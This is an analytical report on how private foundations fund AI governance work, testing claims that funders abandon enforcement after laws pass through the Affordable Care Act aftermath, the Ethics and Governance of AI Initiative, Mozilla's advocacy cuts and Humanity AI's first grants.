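# Why philanthropic funding for AI governance moves toward new ideas and away from enforcement

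## How foundations pay for AI policy work, before and after a law passes

Private foundations pay for much of the independent work that shapes laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the people who do this work are in civil society organisations, such as digital rights associations and consumer bodies, which are independent of government and business and work for a public cause. They analyse draft laws, meet legislators, test software and sometimes go to court. Nobody buys these services, and the companies on the other side have far more to spend. The technology industry spends €113 million a year on lobbying, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Making the AI Act work* (2023), a report by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group. Foundation money also leaves organisations free to pursue their own missions, as the fund argued in *Who's funding AI &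 Society work in Europe?* (2023).

### Foundations, funds and grants

A foundation holds money for charitable purposes and gives it away in grants. Some foundations pay for grants with the returns on an endowment, a sum they keep invested. The Ford Foundation's endowment is $16 billion, according to *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Others give away the fortune of a living donor. A board decides which causes to support, and programme staff choose the recipients, or grantees. AI has been a small item in most foundations' budgets. Julia Reinhardt interviewed foundations in mid-2021 for the European AI Fund's *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*. The American ones typically spent between $3 million and $14 million a year on technology and society, and the European ones between €1 million and €3 million.

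A project grant pays for a defined set of activities within a fixed time. The European AI & Society Fund offered project grants of up to €30,000 each in 2023, according to the listings site fundsforNGOs. They covered activities such as research, advocacy or attending events, with a deadline at the end of 2024. Core funding pays for an organisation's running costs, so the director can spend it on salaries, rent or whatever has become urgent. Germany's Schöpflin Foundation gives core grants of roughly €50,000 to €200,000 a year for three to ten years.

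The difference matters because laws take years. Susan Morgan, who interviewed civil society groups and academics for the same 2021 study, concluded that funding has to follow the legislative timetable, or groups lose it part way through the negotiations. The European AI & Society Fund's *Insights from grantees* (2023) points out that expertise and credibility with decision makers also build up slowly. But core funding is hard to trace. If an organisation uses it to prepare a complaint to a regulator, no list of grants will show that a foundation paid for enforcement.

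In a pooled fund, several foundations pay into one pot and a small staff makes grants on their behalf. The European AI & Society Fund, which began in 2020 as the European AI Fund, works this way. The King Baudouin Foundation, one of its backers, lists ten backers. Humanity AI is a newer American fund, to which ten foundations have promised $500 million over five years. According to the MacArthur Foundation, a member, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pot as "fiscal sponsor", an existing charity that provides a legal and financial home for a new venture. Members also make related grants from their own budgets. So far the pot is much smaller than the $500 million promised. Its first grants, in May 2026, came to $8 million for 12 organisations, with another $10 million for an open call.

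Foundations disagree about pooling their money. Reinhardt found some that valued the chance to reach countries they knew little about, and Morgan saw a pool as a way to avoid duplicate grants and take risks that a single donor might not. Other foundations refuse on principle, either because they dislike the compromises or because they mainly give core funding themselves and think this rules out joining a pool.

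Every few years a foundation reviews its strategy and decides which causes to keep, start or end. The board adopts new priorities, staff turn them into budgets, and grants for dropped causes expire without renewal, even though the grantees may have done everything they promised. At the Open Society Foundations, the network founded by the financier George Soros, the board adopted a new operating model in June 2023, about six months after his son Alex became its chair. European grantees told reporters that nobody had explained the proposed change to them directly, according to Fortune (2023). The network was one of three foundations giving core support to a significant number of groups working on AI regulation in the European Union. That concentration left the field "vulnerable to any change of priorities", according to a funding review that Fortune quoted.

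Reviews also lead to new programmes. While helping to launch Humanity AI, MacArthur was hiring a director for AI Opportunity, a new programme on the economy and the workforce. Foundations do not always wait for a scheduled review before funding new work. After the police murder of George Floyd in 2020, several American funders made founding grants to groups that fight racial bias in AI, such as Data for Black Lives.

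### From campaign to complaint

A common model divides the life of a law into five stages: agenda setting, formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation. *Beyond the Win* (Stachowiak, Robles and colleagues, 2016), a study of what American advocates do after a law has passed, includes this model and adds that a policy can slip backwards at any stage. A hypothetical rule on hiring software shows what outsiders contribute during these stages.

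Agenda setting is the stage at which a problem gets public attention. Suppose employers in some country use software to score recorded job interviews, and no law covers it. Researchers submit matched recordings and find that applicants with a speech impairment get lower scores. A disability organisation takes the result to the newspapers. In formulation, officials and legislators draft a remedy: a yearly bias test, a notice to applicants and a right to complain. Civil society lawyers argue over the definitions, such as whether the rule covers software that only ranks candidates for a human recruiter. In adoption, the legislature votes, and the same lawyers defend wording that employers' associations want to remove.

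At this point the campaign has won, but nobody has decided what counts as a bias test. Officials decide that during implementation, when they turn the law into practice through guidelines, technical standards, new authorities and compliance procedures. An agency might tell employers to compare the scores of men and women but leave out disability, which would defeat the campaign's purpose. Preventing this takes someone who can attend technical meetings and argue about statistics. Advocates told Stachowiak and colleagues that this work differs from lobbying a legislator for a yes or no, because officials want to know why a minimum standard is set where it is and what will follow from applying it. Most of the advocates preferred to work with agencies and disliked the word "watchdog".

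One of the study's cases shows how a policy win can lose value when it is implemented. Advocates in an American state won $70,000 to help provide summer meals for children, but did not fully follow up with the education agency that wrote the grant rules. Under those rules, school districts could pay for only half the equipment they needed. In a second state, advocates helped to write the regulations for an early learning programme and organised support for the districts running it, and the implementation went well. That programme also had a slow phase-in, no net cost and a large district already trying it out, so its success can't be credited to advocacy alone. The study is based on interviews with 11 people, and it illustrates the effects of advocacy more than it measures them.

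Enforcement, which means detecting breaches and seeking a remedy or penalty, has no stage of its own in this model. In the hiring example, it begins when a rejected applicant suspects that the software marked her down. She has to find out that the employer used it, obtain the test results and write a complaint that the authority will accept. If the authority does nothing, a lawyer may take the case to court as strategic litigation, which aims to change how a law applies beyond the parties. Some funders specialise in this. Vink (2023), in *Summer 2023 update on new grants*, reports that the Digital Freedom Fund approved eleven grants, worth just over €400,000 in total, from 34 applications for digital rights cases in Europe. Three of the grants paid for research before any case existed. In the last stage, evaluation, analysts assess whether the law works, for example whether applicants with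 speech impairments now get fairer scores. They may recommend changes, and the cycle starts again.

The skills needed change as a law moves through these stages, so a group that campaigned well may be poorly equipped for what follows. *Making the AI Act work* lists campaigners and policy experts among the most needed for the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, technical experts for implementation, and litigators for enforcement. Nine organisations active on the Act answered its survey in 2023. One considered its skills ready for the next stage, five somewhat ready and three not ready. None considered its funding ready, and five said it was not.

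Some advocates told Stachowiak and colleagues that once a law passed, their job was to win the next one. They would keep a small staff to protect the existing law and hand the rest of that work to other non-profits. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody pays the non-profits that take over.

### Two streams of money

Foundation money for AI policy goes to two areas. AI ethics and accountability work deals with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and lack of redress. The hiring rule falls in this area. AI safety work, which includes technical research and policy, deals with severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as people losing control of a system or using one to build a weapon.

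In the United States, the main funders of AI ethics and accountability work include members of Humanity AI such as Ford, MacArthur, the Mozilla Foundation and Omidyar Network. Their first pooled grants included funding for the AI Now Institute to do policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and for the Center for Democracy and Technology to do civil rights advocacy. The European AI & Society Fund plays a similar role in Europe. Its early backers included Ford, Mozilla, Luminate, the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator.

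AI safety work has a different set of funders. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by the grantmaking platform Manifund, ranks Coefficient Giving first by a wide margin, with about $1 billion for catastrophic risks in 2026. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The list also includes the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI; Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances with Moskovitz; and the Astralis Foundation.

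Safety funding can include legal and policy work as well as technical research. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws and labelling requirements, and Astralis supports the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. Some AI philanthropy fits neither stream. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 American non-profits, to explore how AI could help in areas such as community services and local journalism. Counting that sum as AI policy funding would overstate the total.

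### Three claims and how to test them

Critics say that funders leave once a law passes, that the money goes to AI safety or technical agendas, and that enforcement suffers. Many of these warnings come from organisations that depend on the funding or raise it, which know the field well but also have a stake in where the money goes.

Months before the AI Act passed, *Making the AI Act work* urged readers to resist the "temptation to move on" after adoption, because laws "are not self-executing". Confirming this forecast would require finding funders that paid for work on a law, cut that support after the law passed, and did so at least partly because it had passed. The Open Society board voted while EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, so the Act's adoption cannot have prompted its decision. The end of a project grant is weak evidence if the same foundation then gave core funding.

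At least one funder, the European AI & Society Fund, held or raised its spending after a law passed, which counts against the claim. Its *Call for Proposals* offered grants for implementing the AI Act, and applicants used up the whole budget. *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society* reports €370,000 for three organisations to pursue accountability through the implementation and enforcement of regulation. In an announcement about the Act's implementation, *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart*, the fund said it was "stepping up". But a pooled fund can keep supporting this work while its members cut their own, larger programmes, so a fair count has to include both.

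The claim about safety and technical agendas needs more care, because two different events can produce the same funding totals. Foundations may move money from ethics to safety, or new donors may fund safety while the ethics funders carry on as before. Suppose ethics and safety each receive $20 million one year, and the next year new donors raise safety funding to $180 million while ethics funding stays the same. The ethics share falls from a half to a tenth, even though no foundation has moved money out of ethics. Distinguishing between these explanations requires tracking individual funders' budgets over time.

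Some of the current growth is new money. The OpenAI Foundation made no safety grants in 2025, and Manifund expects it to give $250 million in 2026. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if the listings go ahead. The older safety donors did not necessarily come from ethics work either. Campos and Schiff, in *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, date philanthropy for extreme AI risks to the early 2000s, and Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.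 But new funds can still contain money from existing donors. Lightcone Commons, for example, launched in July 2026 and draws on Tallinn and Moskovitz.

New money could still crowd out older concerns even if no funder changes what it supports. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, ask funders to consider whether "longtermist" groups, which focus on humanity's distant future, draw attention away from existing harms. Researchers could test this better by looking at whom officials meet, which risks they write into guidance, and where experienced staff go to work, because grant totals can't settle the question. Funders can also move money out of legal work without moving it into safety. Humanity AI (2026) limited its $10 million open call to education, labour and the arts, although its founders' priorities had also included democracy and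 security. Applicants may propose work on how AI is governed, but few seem likely to spend the money on a regulator's technical standards.

The enforcement claim is the hardest to test because it holds only if a funder leaves, the work stops or shrinks because nobody else pays for it, and breaches go undetected or unpunished as a result. Civitates' *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* argues that Europe's technology laws will fall short unless civil society helps to monitor companies and gather evidence. Civitates is itself a pooled fund that pays for such work. Good evidence would be a regulator's case that began with a funded complaint, followed by fewer such cases after the grant ended. The claim would be weaker if another foundation took over the funding or the regulator found the same breaches by itself. Weak enforcement alone proves little, since a vague law or an understaffed authority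 could also cause it.

Foundations may never have paid for much enforcement in the first place. Morgan's interviewees in 2021 most often named investigation and strategic litigation as the skills to strengthen. Neither was among the six skills the European AI Fund said it had supported in its first two rounds of grants, three years before the AI Act passed.

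## What funders did after the Affordable Care Act

American health funders were worrying about this pattern years before the EU proposed its AI Act. On 23 March 2010 President Obama signed the Affordable Care Act (ACA), which aimed to bring insurance to more than 26 million people, according to Grantmakers In Health's *Health Reform Five Years Later* (2015). The law expanded Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and created marketplaces where others could buy subsidised private insurance. States had to build the marketplaces, replace outdated computer systems and find the people who qualified before the launch in 2014. Meanwhile the House of Representatives voted repeatedly for repeal, and in 2012 the Supreme Court let states refuse the Medicaid expansion. Advocates therefore had to help put the law into practice while also defending it.

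### What happened to the campaign's money

Funding fell most sharply at Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, community groups and think tanks that ran the grassroots campaign for the law. Its lobbying arm reported $19.5 million in contributions for the fiscal year ending in June 2010 and $0.2 million the next year. Nonprofit Quarterly (2012) took these figures from the group's tax filings and called them a demonstration of "the fickleness of foundation money".

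The 99% fall straight after the win is weaker evidence for the critics' view than it seems. The figures cover only one legal arm of the coalition. American non-profits also tend to record a multi-year pledge as income in the year they receive it, so some of the $19.5 million may have paid for later work. Richard Kirsch, who managed the campaign, also explained in The Washington Post's *The group that got health reform passed is declaring victory* that HCAN's founders had planned to shut it down once the law passed. The steering committee kept it open until the end of 2013 to make sure the victory lasted. By then Kirsch believed that the law was "here to stay" and that other organisations could defend it. In February 2017 two former staff members revived the coalition to fight repeal, according to InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups.

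HCAN's main foundation backer, The Atlantic Philanthropies, was giving away its whole endowment before closing, and the president who had started most of its health reform grants had left. Either change could have reduced grants to HCAN even if Congress had voted the law down.

Atlantic's own staff say they planned badly for what came after the vote. Steve McConnell, who ran its American programmes, told Booth in *Could Foundations Have Mounted A Better Defense of the Affordable Care Act?* that with a group preparing for implementation from the start, "We would not have been caught flatfooted." He said nobody had set one up because board members who thought they were buying a health law for $25 million might have balked if staff had asked for another $10 million or more to implement it. Staff who want a board to approve a campaign therefore have a reason to leave the later costs out of the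 proposal.

Atlantic was late, but it kept funding health work. It put $42.8 million into KidsWell, a campaign that pressed states to enrol low-income families, compared with $27 million for HCAN, according to The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Health System Reform*. At the end of 2012, McConnell also asked the board for $10 million for immigration reform, and it agreed. Someone counting only new causes could take that grant as a sign that the foundation was moving on, although it was still paying for health work.

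### The funders that stayed

Many other health foundations stayed as well, and some increased their spending. Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders, surveyed 224 foundations in 2014, and 41% replied. Of those, 88% had supported health reform in the previous four years, and three-quarters of the supporters said most of this work related to the ACA. Foundations that had done nothing were probably less likely to reply, so these percentages are likely too high for the field as a whole. Even if none of the foundations that failed to reply did any such work, about a quarter of all 224 would still have devoted most of their health reform work to a law that had already passed.

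Some funders changed their priorities to support the ACA's implementation. When the REACH Healthcare Foundation in Kansas wrote its five-year plan in 2010, implementing the ACA was at the bottom of the list. By the time of the survey, it was a significant part of the foundation's work. Kansas funders also pooled $450,000 to help local organisations apply for federal money under the law, and the applications brought in about $20 million. Nationally, nine foundations paid into an ACA Implementation Fund, which let smaller foundations contribute without hiring their own health policy experts.

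The California Endowment went furthest. Its board set aside several hundred million dollars over four years, on top of its normal grants. The state government was unwilling to advertise the Medicaid expansion, so the foundation gave tens of millions of dollars to the department responsible for enrolment. It also spent about $20 million over three years on partnerships with Spanish-language media. Officials had expected perhaps 1.2 million people to join through the expansion, but 3.5 million had joined by the time Booth spoke to the foundation's staff. The staff said only that they would "like to think" they had played some role, which is fair because the state's forecast may have been too low.

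These examples don't fit well with a general rule that funders leave after a win, but they do show that funders preferred some kinds of implementation to others. In the Grantmakers In Health survey, 41% of respondents put outreach and enrolment among their highest priorities, but fewer than 10% named monitoring and evaluation as one of their main activities. A foundation can show its board how many people enrolled, whereas checking whether insurers and state agencies obey the rules rarely produces a number like that. Such checking is closer to what critics of AI funding mean by enforcement.

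Funding was also scarcer where the law faced more opposition. More than 80% of western funders in the survey paid for advocacy on health reform, compared with 30% of southern funders. Foundations that did pay for work in hostile states could be almost the only source of support. "The foundations propped up that entire world," one advocate said of enrolment work in such a state.

Advocates in several states feared that this support was already fading. One said enrolment would take three to five years and doubted that funders would keep up their energy that long. They had some reason to worry, because foundations in the survey ranked care coordination and health costs at the top of the most critical issues for the next two years and enrolment near the bottom. But the survey ranked issues and didn't measure spending, and a funder might rank enrolment low because its state had already enrolled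 most of the people who qualified.

### What the Atlas Learning Project concluded

As Atlantic prepared to close, it paid for the Atlas Learning Project, a three-year effort to draw lessons from the advocacy that it and others had funded in the United States. The Center for Evaluation Innovation, an American research group, coordinated the project. It involved hundreds of interviews and produced more than 20 publications, according to The Change Agency's *Funding advocacy and policy change*.

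*Beyond the Win* was one of them. Stachowiak and colleagues interviewed 11 people from nine organisations that carry out or fund advocacy. The interviewees stressed technical knowledge and cooperation with agencies. The researchers had assumed that advocates "pivot" from campaigning to implementation and had planned to ask how, but the interviewees said that experienced advocates prepare for implementation while they are still campaigning.

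The study's two contrasting cases show why an early start matters. The advocates who won the summer meals money saw their chance at the end of the legislative session, before they had built any support inside the education agency. The rules paid for only half the equipment because schools would also use it during the school year. Someone reading a draft might well have spotted this problem.

In the early learning case, advocates found school districts willing to go first as examples. They set up groups across the state where districts could work through problems together. They also approached private funders early, which gave them money for a fuller study of what was and wasn't working. A foundation that waited until the final vote to consider a grant would have missed much of this.

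Winning in a legislature can also leave advocates without the contacts they need next. A group that spent years getting to know state legislators may find that local officials or a new commission will carry out the law. It still needs its ties to the legislators, because they may repeal the law after the next election. For a while, a successful campaign needs more staff than it did before the vote, just as a funder with a fixed end date is preparing its last payment.

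A second Atlas brief is about the funders. In a 2017 summary of it, Grantmakers In Health wrote that funders often set separate goals and time limits for advocacy, suspend their support after what they see as a win, and turn to new goals with new grantees. Downes argues in *No More Half Measures* that opponents can then undo the win, or advocates can enter the next fight no stronger than before. Downes also sees a risk in the opposite approach, where a funder pays for training and organisational development without linking it to a policy goal. This can distract advocates from their work and produce no policy change.

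The brief advises funders to work out where each grant falls in the full timeline of a policy goal, and to adjust grants as advocates' needs change. It also suggests giving the board two sets of goals from the start, one for policy and one for the strength of the organisations. That might have helped McConnell, whose board had the goal of passing a bill but no stated goal for the years afterward.

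### Why funders leave, and what interviews can show

*Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) looks more closely at how foundations end their programmes, drawing on interviews with 30 leaders from 17 foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and the Open Society Foundations. Several respondents described a natural movement towards "the next thing" as a programme nears its end. Leaders said they chose new directions by considering their foundation's mission and values, how long it had already invested, what had worked, its reputation in a field and where it saw funding opportunities. The passage of a law is not among these reasons for choosing the next cause. The study does not rank reasons for leaving the last one.

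The California Endowment commissioned the study to plan its own exit from a ten-year programme in selected communities, and two of the three authors worked there. Most of the foundations studied ran programmes tied to particular places, seven had a policy focus, and only a handful of the people interviewed had been through a complete exit. Still, the study includes details that grant lists would miss. A Ford representative recalled a period when staff could not tell groups whether they would get any more money. MacArthur kept funding half of its original communities beyond the ten years it had promised, though a simple count of exits might record this as a departure.

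Cao Yu and colleagues studied only foundations that had left or were leaving a long-running programme. That makes sense for learning how to leave well, but the study can't show how often foundations leave because it excludes those that stayed.

*Beyond the Win* also covers only 11 people, who were not a random sample. Even if 11 funders were chosen at random and six had cut their support after a win, the true share among all funders could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The paper presents its findings as a starting point.

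Combining the Atlas publications does not solve this, because they are not independent. Atlantic paid for the project, and its former staff are among the witnesses. Grantmakers In Health opens its account of the problem with a quotation from Booth's article, which was part of the project. Grantmakers In Health also says that funders "often" suspend support, but gives no figure. Small interview studies are good at showing that something happens and how. McConnell's account of the missing $10 million is good evidence of that kind, especially because it reflects badly on his own foundation.

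### The same complaint outside health

Education funders separately reached a similar diagnosis. Among those that supported policy change in 2010, 72% paid for advocacy and only 38% for implementation, according to Grantmakers for Education's *Implementing Education Policy* (2011). These figures come from a single survey at one point in time, and some of the funders that paid only for advocacy may have been backing policies that had not passed yet, so there was nothing to implement. Following the same funders for several years would show how many left after their policies passed.

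Robert Schwartz of Harvard's education school said that foundations too often "move on before those policies have taken hold". Paul Herdman, president of the Rodel Foundation of Delaware, complained that they chase the "next bling". His foundation had helped Delaware win a large federal education grant and then stayed to support the reforms the state had promised in return. In May 2011 more than 60 grantmakers spent three days at Harvard studying how to support a policy after its adoption.

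A decade later, Shane Murphy Goldsmith, who leads the Liberty Hill Foundation in Los Angeles, was still accusing philanthropy of "declaring victory at the starting line" in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. One example was a Californian juvenile justice law from 2000 that was supposed to fund community organisations with good records. Instead, millions of dollars sat unspent or went to programmes with poor records. Organisers and foundations later won community representatives a place on the committee that controls the funds. Within two years, more than $20 million had gone to services for young people through community organisations. Goldsmith's foundation funds this kind of work, so the account may be partial, but the case suggests that funders can repair a neglected law long after it passes.

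American tax rules do not explain the neglect. Private foundations generally cannot earmark grants for lobbying, which limits what they can do before a vote. Most implementation work counts as ordinary charitable activity, as funders heard at FCCP's *What Happens After the "Win"?*, a briefing on state and local campaign finance reforms. Private foundations should therefore find it legally easier to fund a law's implementation than the campaign to pass it.

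## American funding for AI ethics, 2017 to 2026

American funders of AI ethics and accountability work have never had a law to stay with or leave, as health funders did, because Congress has still not passed a broad law on AI. Their spending has been uneven even so, with pushes around 2017 and 2020, a reported lull by 2023 and larger promises since. The American record is therefore a useful check on the claim that funders leave once a law passes, since the passage of such a law can't explain the lull.

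### A fund that spent what it had

On 10 January 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman announced a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. Two university centres would host it, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The fund became known as the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative.

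GeekWire reported that Hoffman and Omidyar promised $10 million each, Knight $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta $1 million each. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the Initiative as it was ending, give a total of $26 million, which is $1 million less, probably because they do not list Pallotta. They credit Omidyar's share to Luminate, a foundation from the same philanthropic group that later cut back in Europe.

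The donors were reacting to events in 2016. The newsroom ProPublica had reported racial bias in software that American law enforcement used, and misinformation had spread on social media around the Brexit vote and the presidential election. Martin Tisné of Luminate remembered that the field was moving fast and "hadn't taken shape at all".

The two host centres, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ($8.3 million) and the MIT Media Lab ($6.2 million), received 62% of the $23.3 million that the Initiative gave to 39 grantees. Including the host centres, universities received 80%, while four advocacy organisations shared 5%. The Initiative's director and the host centres wanted to move quickly, so they found most of the other recipients through their own networks, which probably contributed to this concentration. An open call accounted for only seven awards, worth $750,000 in total.

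This money paid for more than 250 publications. Etulain and colleagues sampled 45 academic papers and found that about a third had at least 100 citations and almost as many had five or fewer. Some of the research reached governments. The AI Now Institute, then at New York University, worked on algorithmic impact assessments, a way for public agencies to examine and account for their automated systems. It reported that Canada's government had proposed requiring such assessments for all its automated decision systems.

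The small advocacy grants led to some of the clearest legal results. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) received $500,000 and hired a lawyer, who worked on a campaign that helped win eight local bans on face surveillance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, received $235,000. It filed a brief supporting defendants who wanted to challenge the DNA analysis software that implicated them in crimes, and the court ordered the software company to show the defence its code. EFF was also part of a long campaign for New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, which the city council passed in June 2020. The law requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology they intend to use.

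Ten of the 39 grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or company practice. Most of these accounts come from the grantees themselves, and nobody can tell how much one grant added to a campaign with many members. The court order is easier to trace, though EFF was supporting a case that the defendants' lawyers were already arguing.

EFF's briefs are the closest thing to enforcement in the portfolio. The lawyers relied on rights defendants already have, so they didn't need an AI law. But EFF's grant was only 1% of the Initiative's spending. Adding the whole ACLU grant, which also supported a lawsuit over public records, brings the share to 3%.

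The only reason Etulain and colleagues give for the Initiative's end is that its funding was running out. The donors had paid into a single fund, and the Initiative spent it, making nine grants in 2017, 15 in 2018 and 14 in 2019. The last projects ran until 2022. Nearly all the grants were made before New York's vote on police surveillance, so the vote can't have prompted the end of grantmaking. A second round of funding would have needed a new decision from each donor.

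Some of the work continued after the Initiative ended. The Markup, a newsroom that investigates technology, began with $750,000 from the Initiative and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant, almost as much as the Initiative itself. The Ford Foundation took over support for DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy. At least one of the original donors, Knight, also stayed in the field. In May 2023 it announced $30 million for a technology ethics institute at Georgetown University, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). The grant was six times Knight's contribution to the Initiative and again went to a university.

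### The racial bias grants and the lull of 2023

The funding push that followed George Floyd's murder in 2020 had a narrower purpose. Some of the money went to organisations led by researchers who had documented racial bias in AI. Timnit Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 with $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford, the Kapor Center, the Open Society Foundations and Rockefeller. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million from a similar group of funders. Ford also launched a fund for work on algorithmic bias against disabled people.

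In 2021 the European AI & Society Fund expected American grants for work against bias to keep growing, and it recommended that European funders look for parallels. Two years later it interviewed a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation and reported that the trend was "already receding". Hardly any new funders had appeared since 2020.

This is one person's impression, unsupported by figures. The interviewee worked at one of the main funders and was well placed to notice a change, but other evidence from the same year suggests the opposite. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported an increase in AI grants that July. In November, MacArthur and nine other foundations announced that they were "already investing" more than $200 million in AI that serves the public (MacArthur Foundation, *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, 2023). MacArthur also wrote in *Navigating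 the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance* that it expected its own work on AI governance to keep growing.

Both accounts can be true. The interviewee was describing grants to combat bias, whereas the $200 million also covered international rules, help for workers, and projects that use AI to improve people's lives. The words "already investing" also suggest that much of the sum was existing spending under a new label. The evidence supports a lull in anti-bias grants and in the arrival of new funders, but it does not show that total spending on AI ethics fell.

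Success does not seem to explain why foundations leave. If it did, they should still have been funding this campaign in 2023, when there was no federal law. The campaign did have smaller wins. After Gebru and Buolamwini's research on facial recognition, Amazon and IBM pulled back on the technology, and some cities banned their own officials from using it. But the companies' retreat seems to have attracted money, since it came in 2020, a year before five foundations helped Gebru start DAIR.

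So funding can level off without a legislative win. We can't tell from the American case whether a win would also drive funders away, because it doesn't include one on that scale.

The $200 million announcement followed politics more closely than legislation. The ten foundations said they were aligning their grants with a framework from Vice President Kamala Harris. By February 2025, the new Trump administration was rolling back the first federal AI rules, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The next large funding pledge came eight months later, when there was less federal policy to implement.

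### Mozilla closes its advocacy division

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, makes grants and also campaigns with its own staff. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative gave it $250,000 for a fellowship programme, and one fellow testified about disinformation to a committee of the House of Representatives.

On 30 October 2024 the Mozilla Foundation's executive director, Nabiha Syed, told staff by email that the advocacy and global programmes divisions were "no longer a part of our structure", according to Silicon UK's *Mozilla Foundation Confirms Layoffs, Eliminates Advocacy Division* (2024). The foundation cut about 30% of its staff. *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (Darmody, 2024) reported that its spokesman, Brandon Borrman, would not give the exact number.

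Syed gave general reasons. In *Mozilla Foundation Axes Staff, Halting Advocacy Efforts*, Quinn quotes her as saying that a "relentless onslaught of change" required "laser focus", which sometimes meant giving up excellent past work "because it won't get us to the next peak".

After the first reports, Borrman added that the restructuring "has not dropped advocacy". He told Engadget that advocacy was "still a central tenet" of the foundation's work and that Mozilla was revisiting its approach. His statement may be true, since staff in other teams can campaign. But he did not say who would do the work, and a foundation that closes a division usually loses people who know the legislators and the history of each bill.

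Quinn blames business goals and points out that the foundation and its subsidiaries reported more than $1.2 billion in financial assets in 2022. Mozilla therefore probably didn't run out of money, although a charity can't always spend what its subsidiaries hold. The passages he quotes from the email show a leader dropping work she considered excellent in favour of something newer. They don't mention business goals, or any law that Mozilla had helped to pass. Critics of foundations describe the same habit, but they expect it to follow a legislative win.

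The restructuring is also weak evidence about grants, because it removed Mozilla's own campaigners and none of the reports shows that Mozilla gave other organisations less. Within a year Mozilla had joined a much larger funding effort.

### Humanity AI and where its first grants went

Mozilla and nine other foundations launched Humanity AI in October 2025. Besides the technology funders Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, the members include Lumina, Mellon, Doris Duke, Kapor, Packard and the Siegel Family Endowment. They promised $500 million over five years. The average of $100 million a year is a lot for this field but a tenth of Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending on catastrophic risks.

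Humanity AI's promise is hard to compare with the $200 million of 2023 because the two coalitions differ in membership and purpose. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) lists the Open Society Foundations as a member of the earlier coalition, but they are not among Humanity AI's founders. Each member of Humanity AI has agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The MacArthur Foundation counts protecting artists' work from theft as part of culture. A member could therefore keep its promise without funding any work on AI law.

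The first pooled grants give a better idea of what the members want to do together. The Ford Foundation lists ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million. The $3 million grant is for AI Civics, a programme that two organisations are starting together, so the 11 grants reach 12 organisations. Mellon lists only nine of the ten recipients of $500,000 grants, and Omidyar Network lists only seven. The table sorts all 11 grants by the purpose Ford gives for each.

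| Main purpose | Grants | Total | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 4 | $2 million | AI Now Institute, Council on Foreign Relations, DAIR, Partnership on AI |
| New ideas | 1 | $0.5 million | Kinfolk Tech |
| Public education | 3 | $4 million | AI Civics, Pulitzer Center, Student Defense |
| Advocacy and accountability | 3 | $1.5 million | Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, TechEquity |
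| Enforcement | 0 | $0 | None |

Public education gets half the money, mainly because of AI Civics, which will begin with discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI. The Pulitzer Center will train journalists, and Student Defense will write guidance for colleges adopting AI. Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to "reimagine how people remember".

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Council on Foreign Relations will produce "policy-relevant ideas and analysis", so its grant could go under new ideas instead of research. The advocacy row matters more, because work to hold companies accountable can include enforcement. Counting all three grants in that row as enforcement would raise enforcement's share from zero to 19%.

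The funders' descriptions make that generous count hard to defend. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* describes the Center for Democracy and Technology and TechEquity as turning communities' needs into "regulatory requirements", which means shaping rules. It describes the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice as building grassroots knowledge and connecting researchers with communities. None of the 11 descriptions mentions a lawsuit, a complaint to a regulator or checks on whether companies obey a particular law. The organizations may still do such work, since a one-sentence description leaves a lot out.

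The lack of a broad federal law explains only part of this gap, because EFF had already shown that lawyers could challenge software under older law. At least one Humanity AI member also pays for legal action outside the pool. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in 2025 that Omidyar Network had supported antitrust lawsuits against Google and helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion from non-profit to for-profit status. A search for grants labelled "AI enforcement" could easily miss the Google cases.

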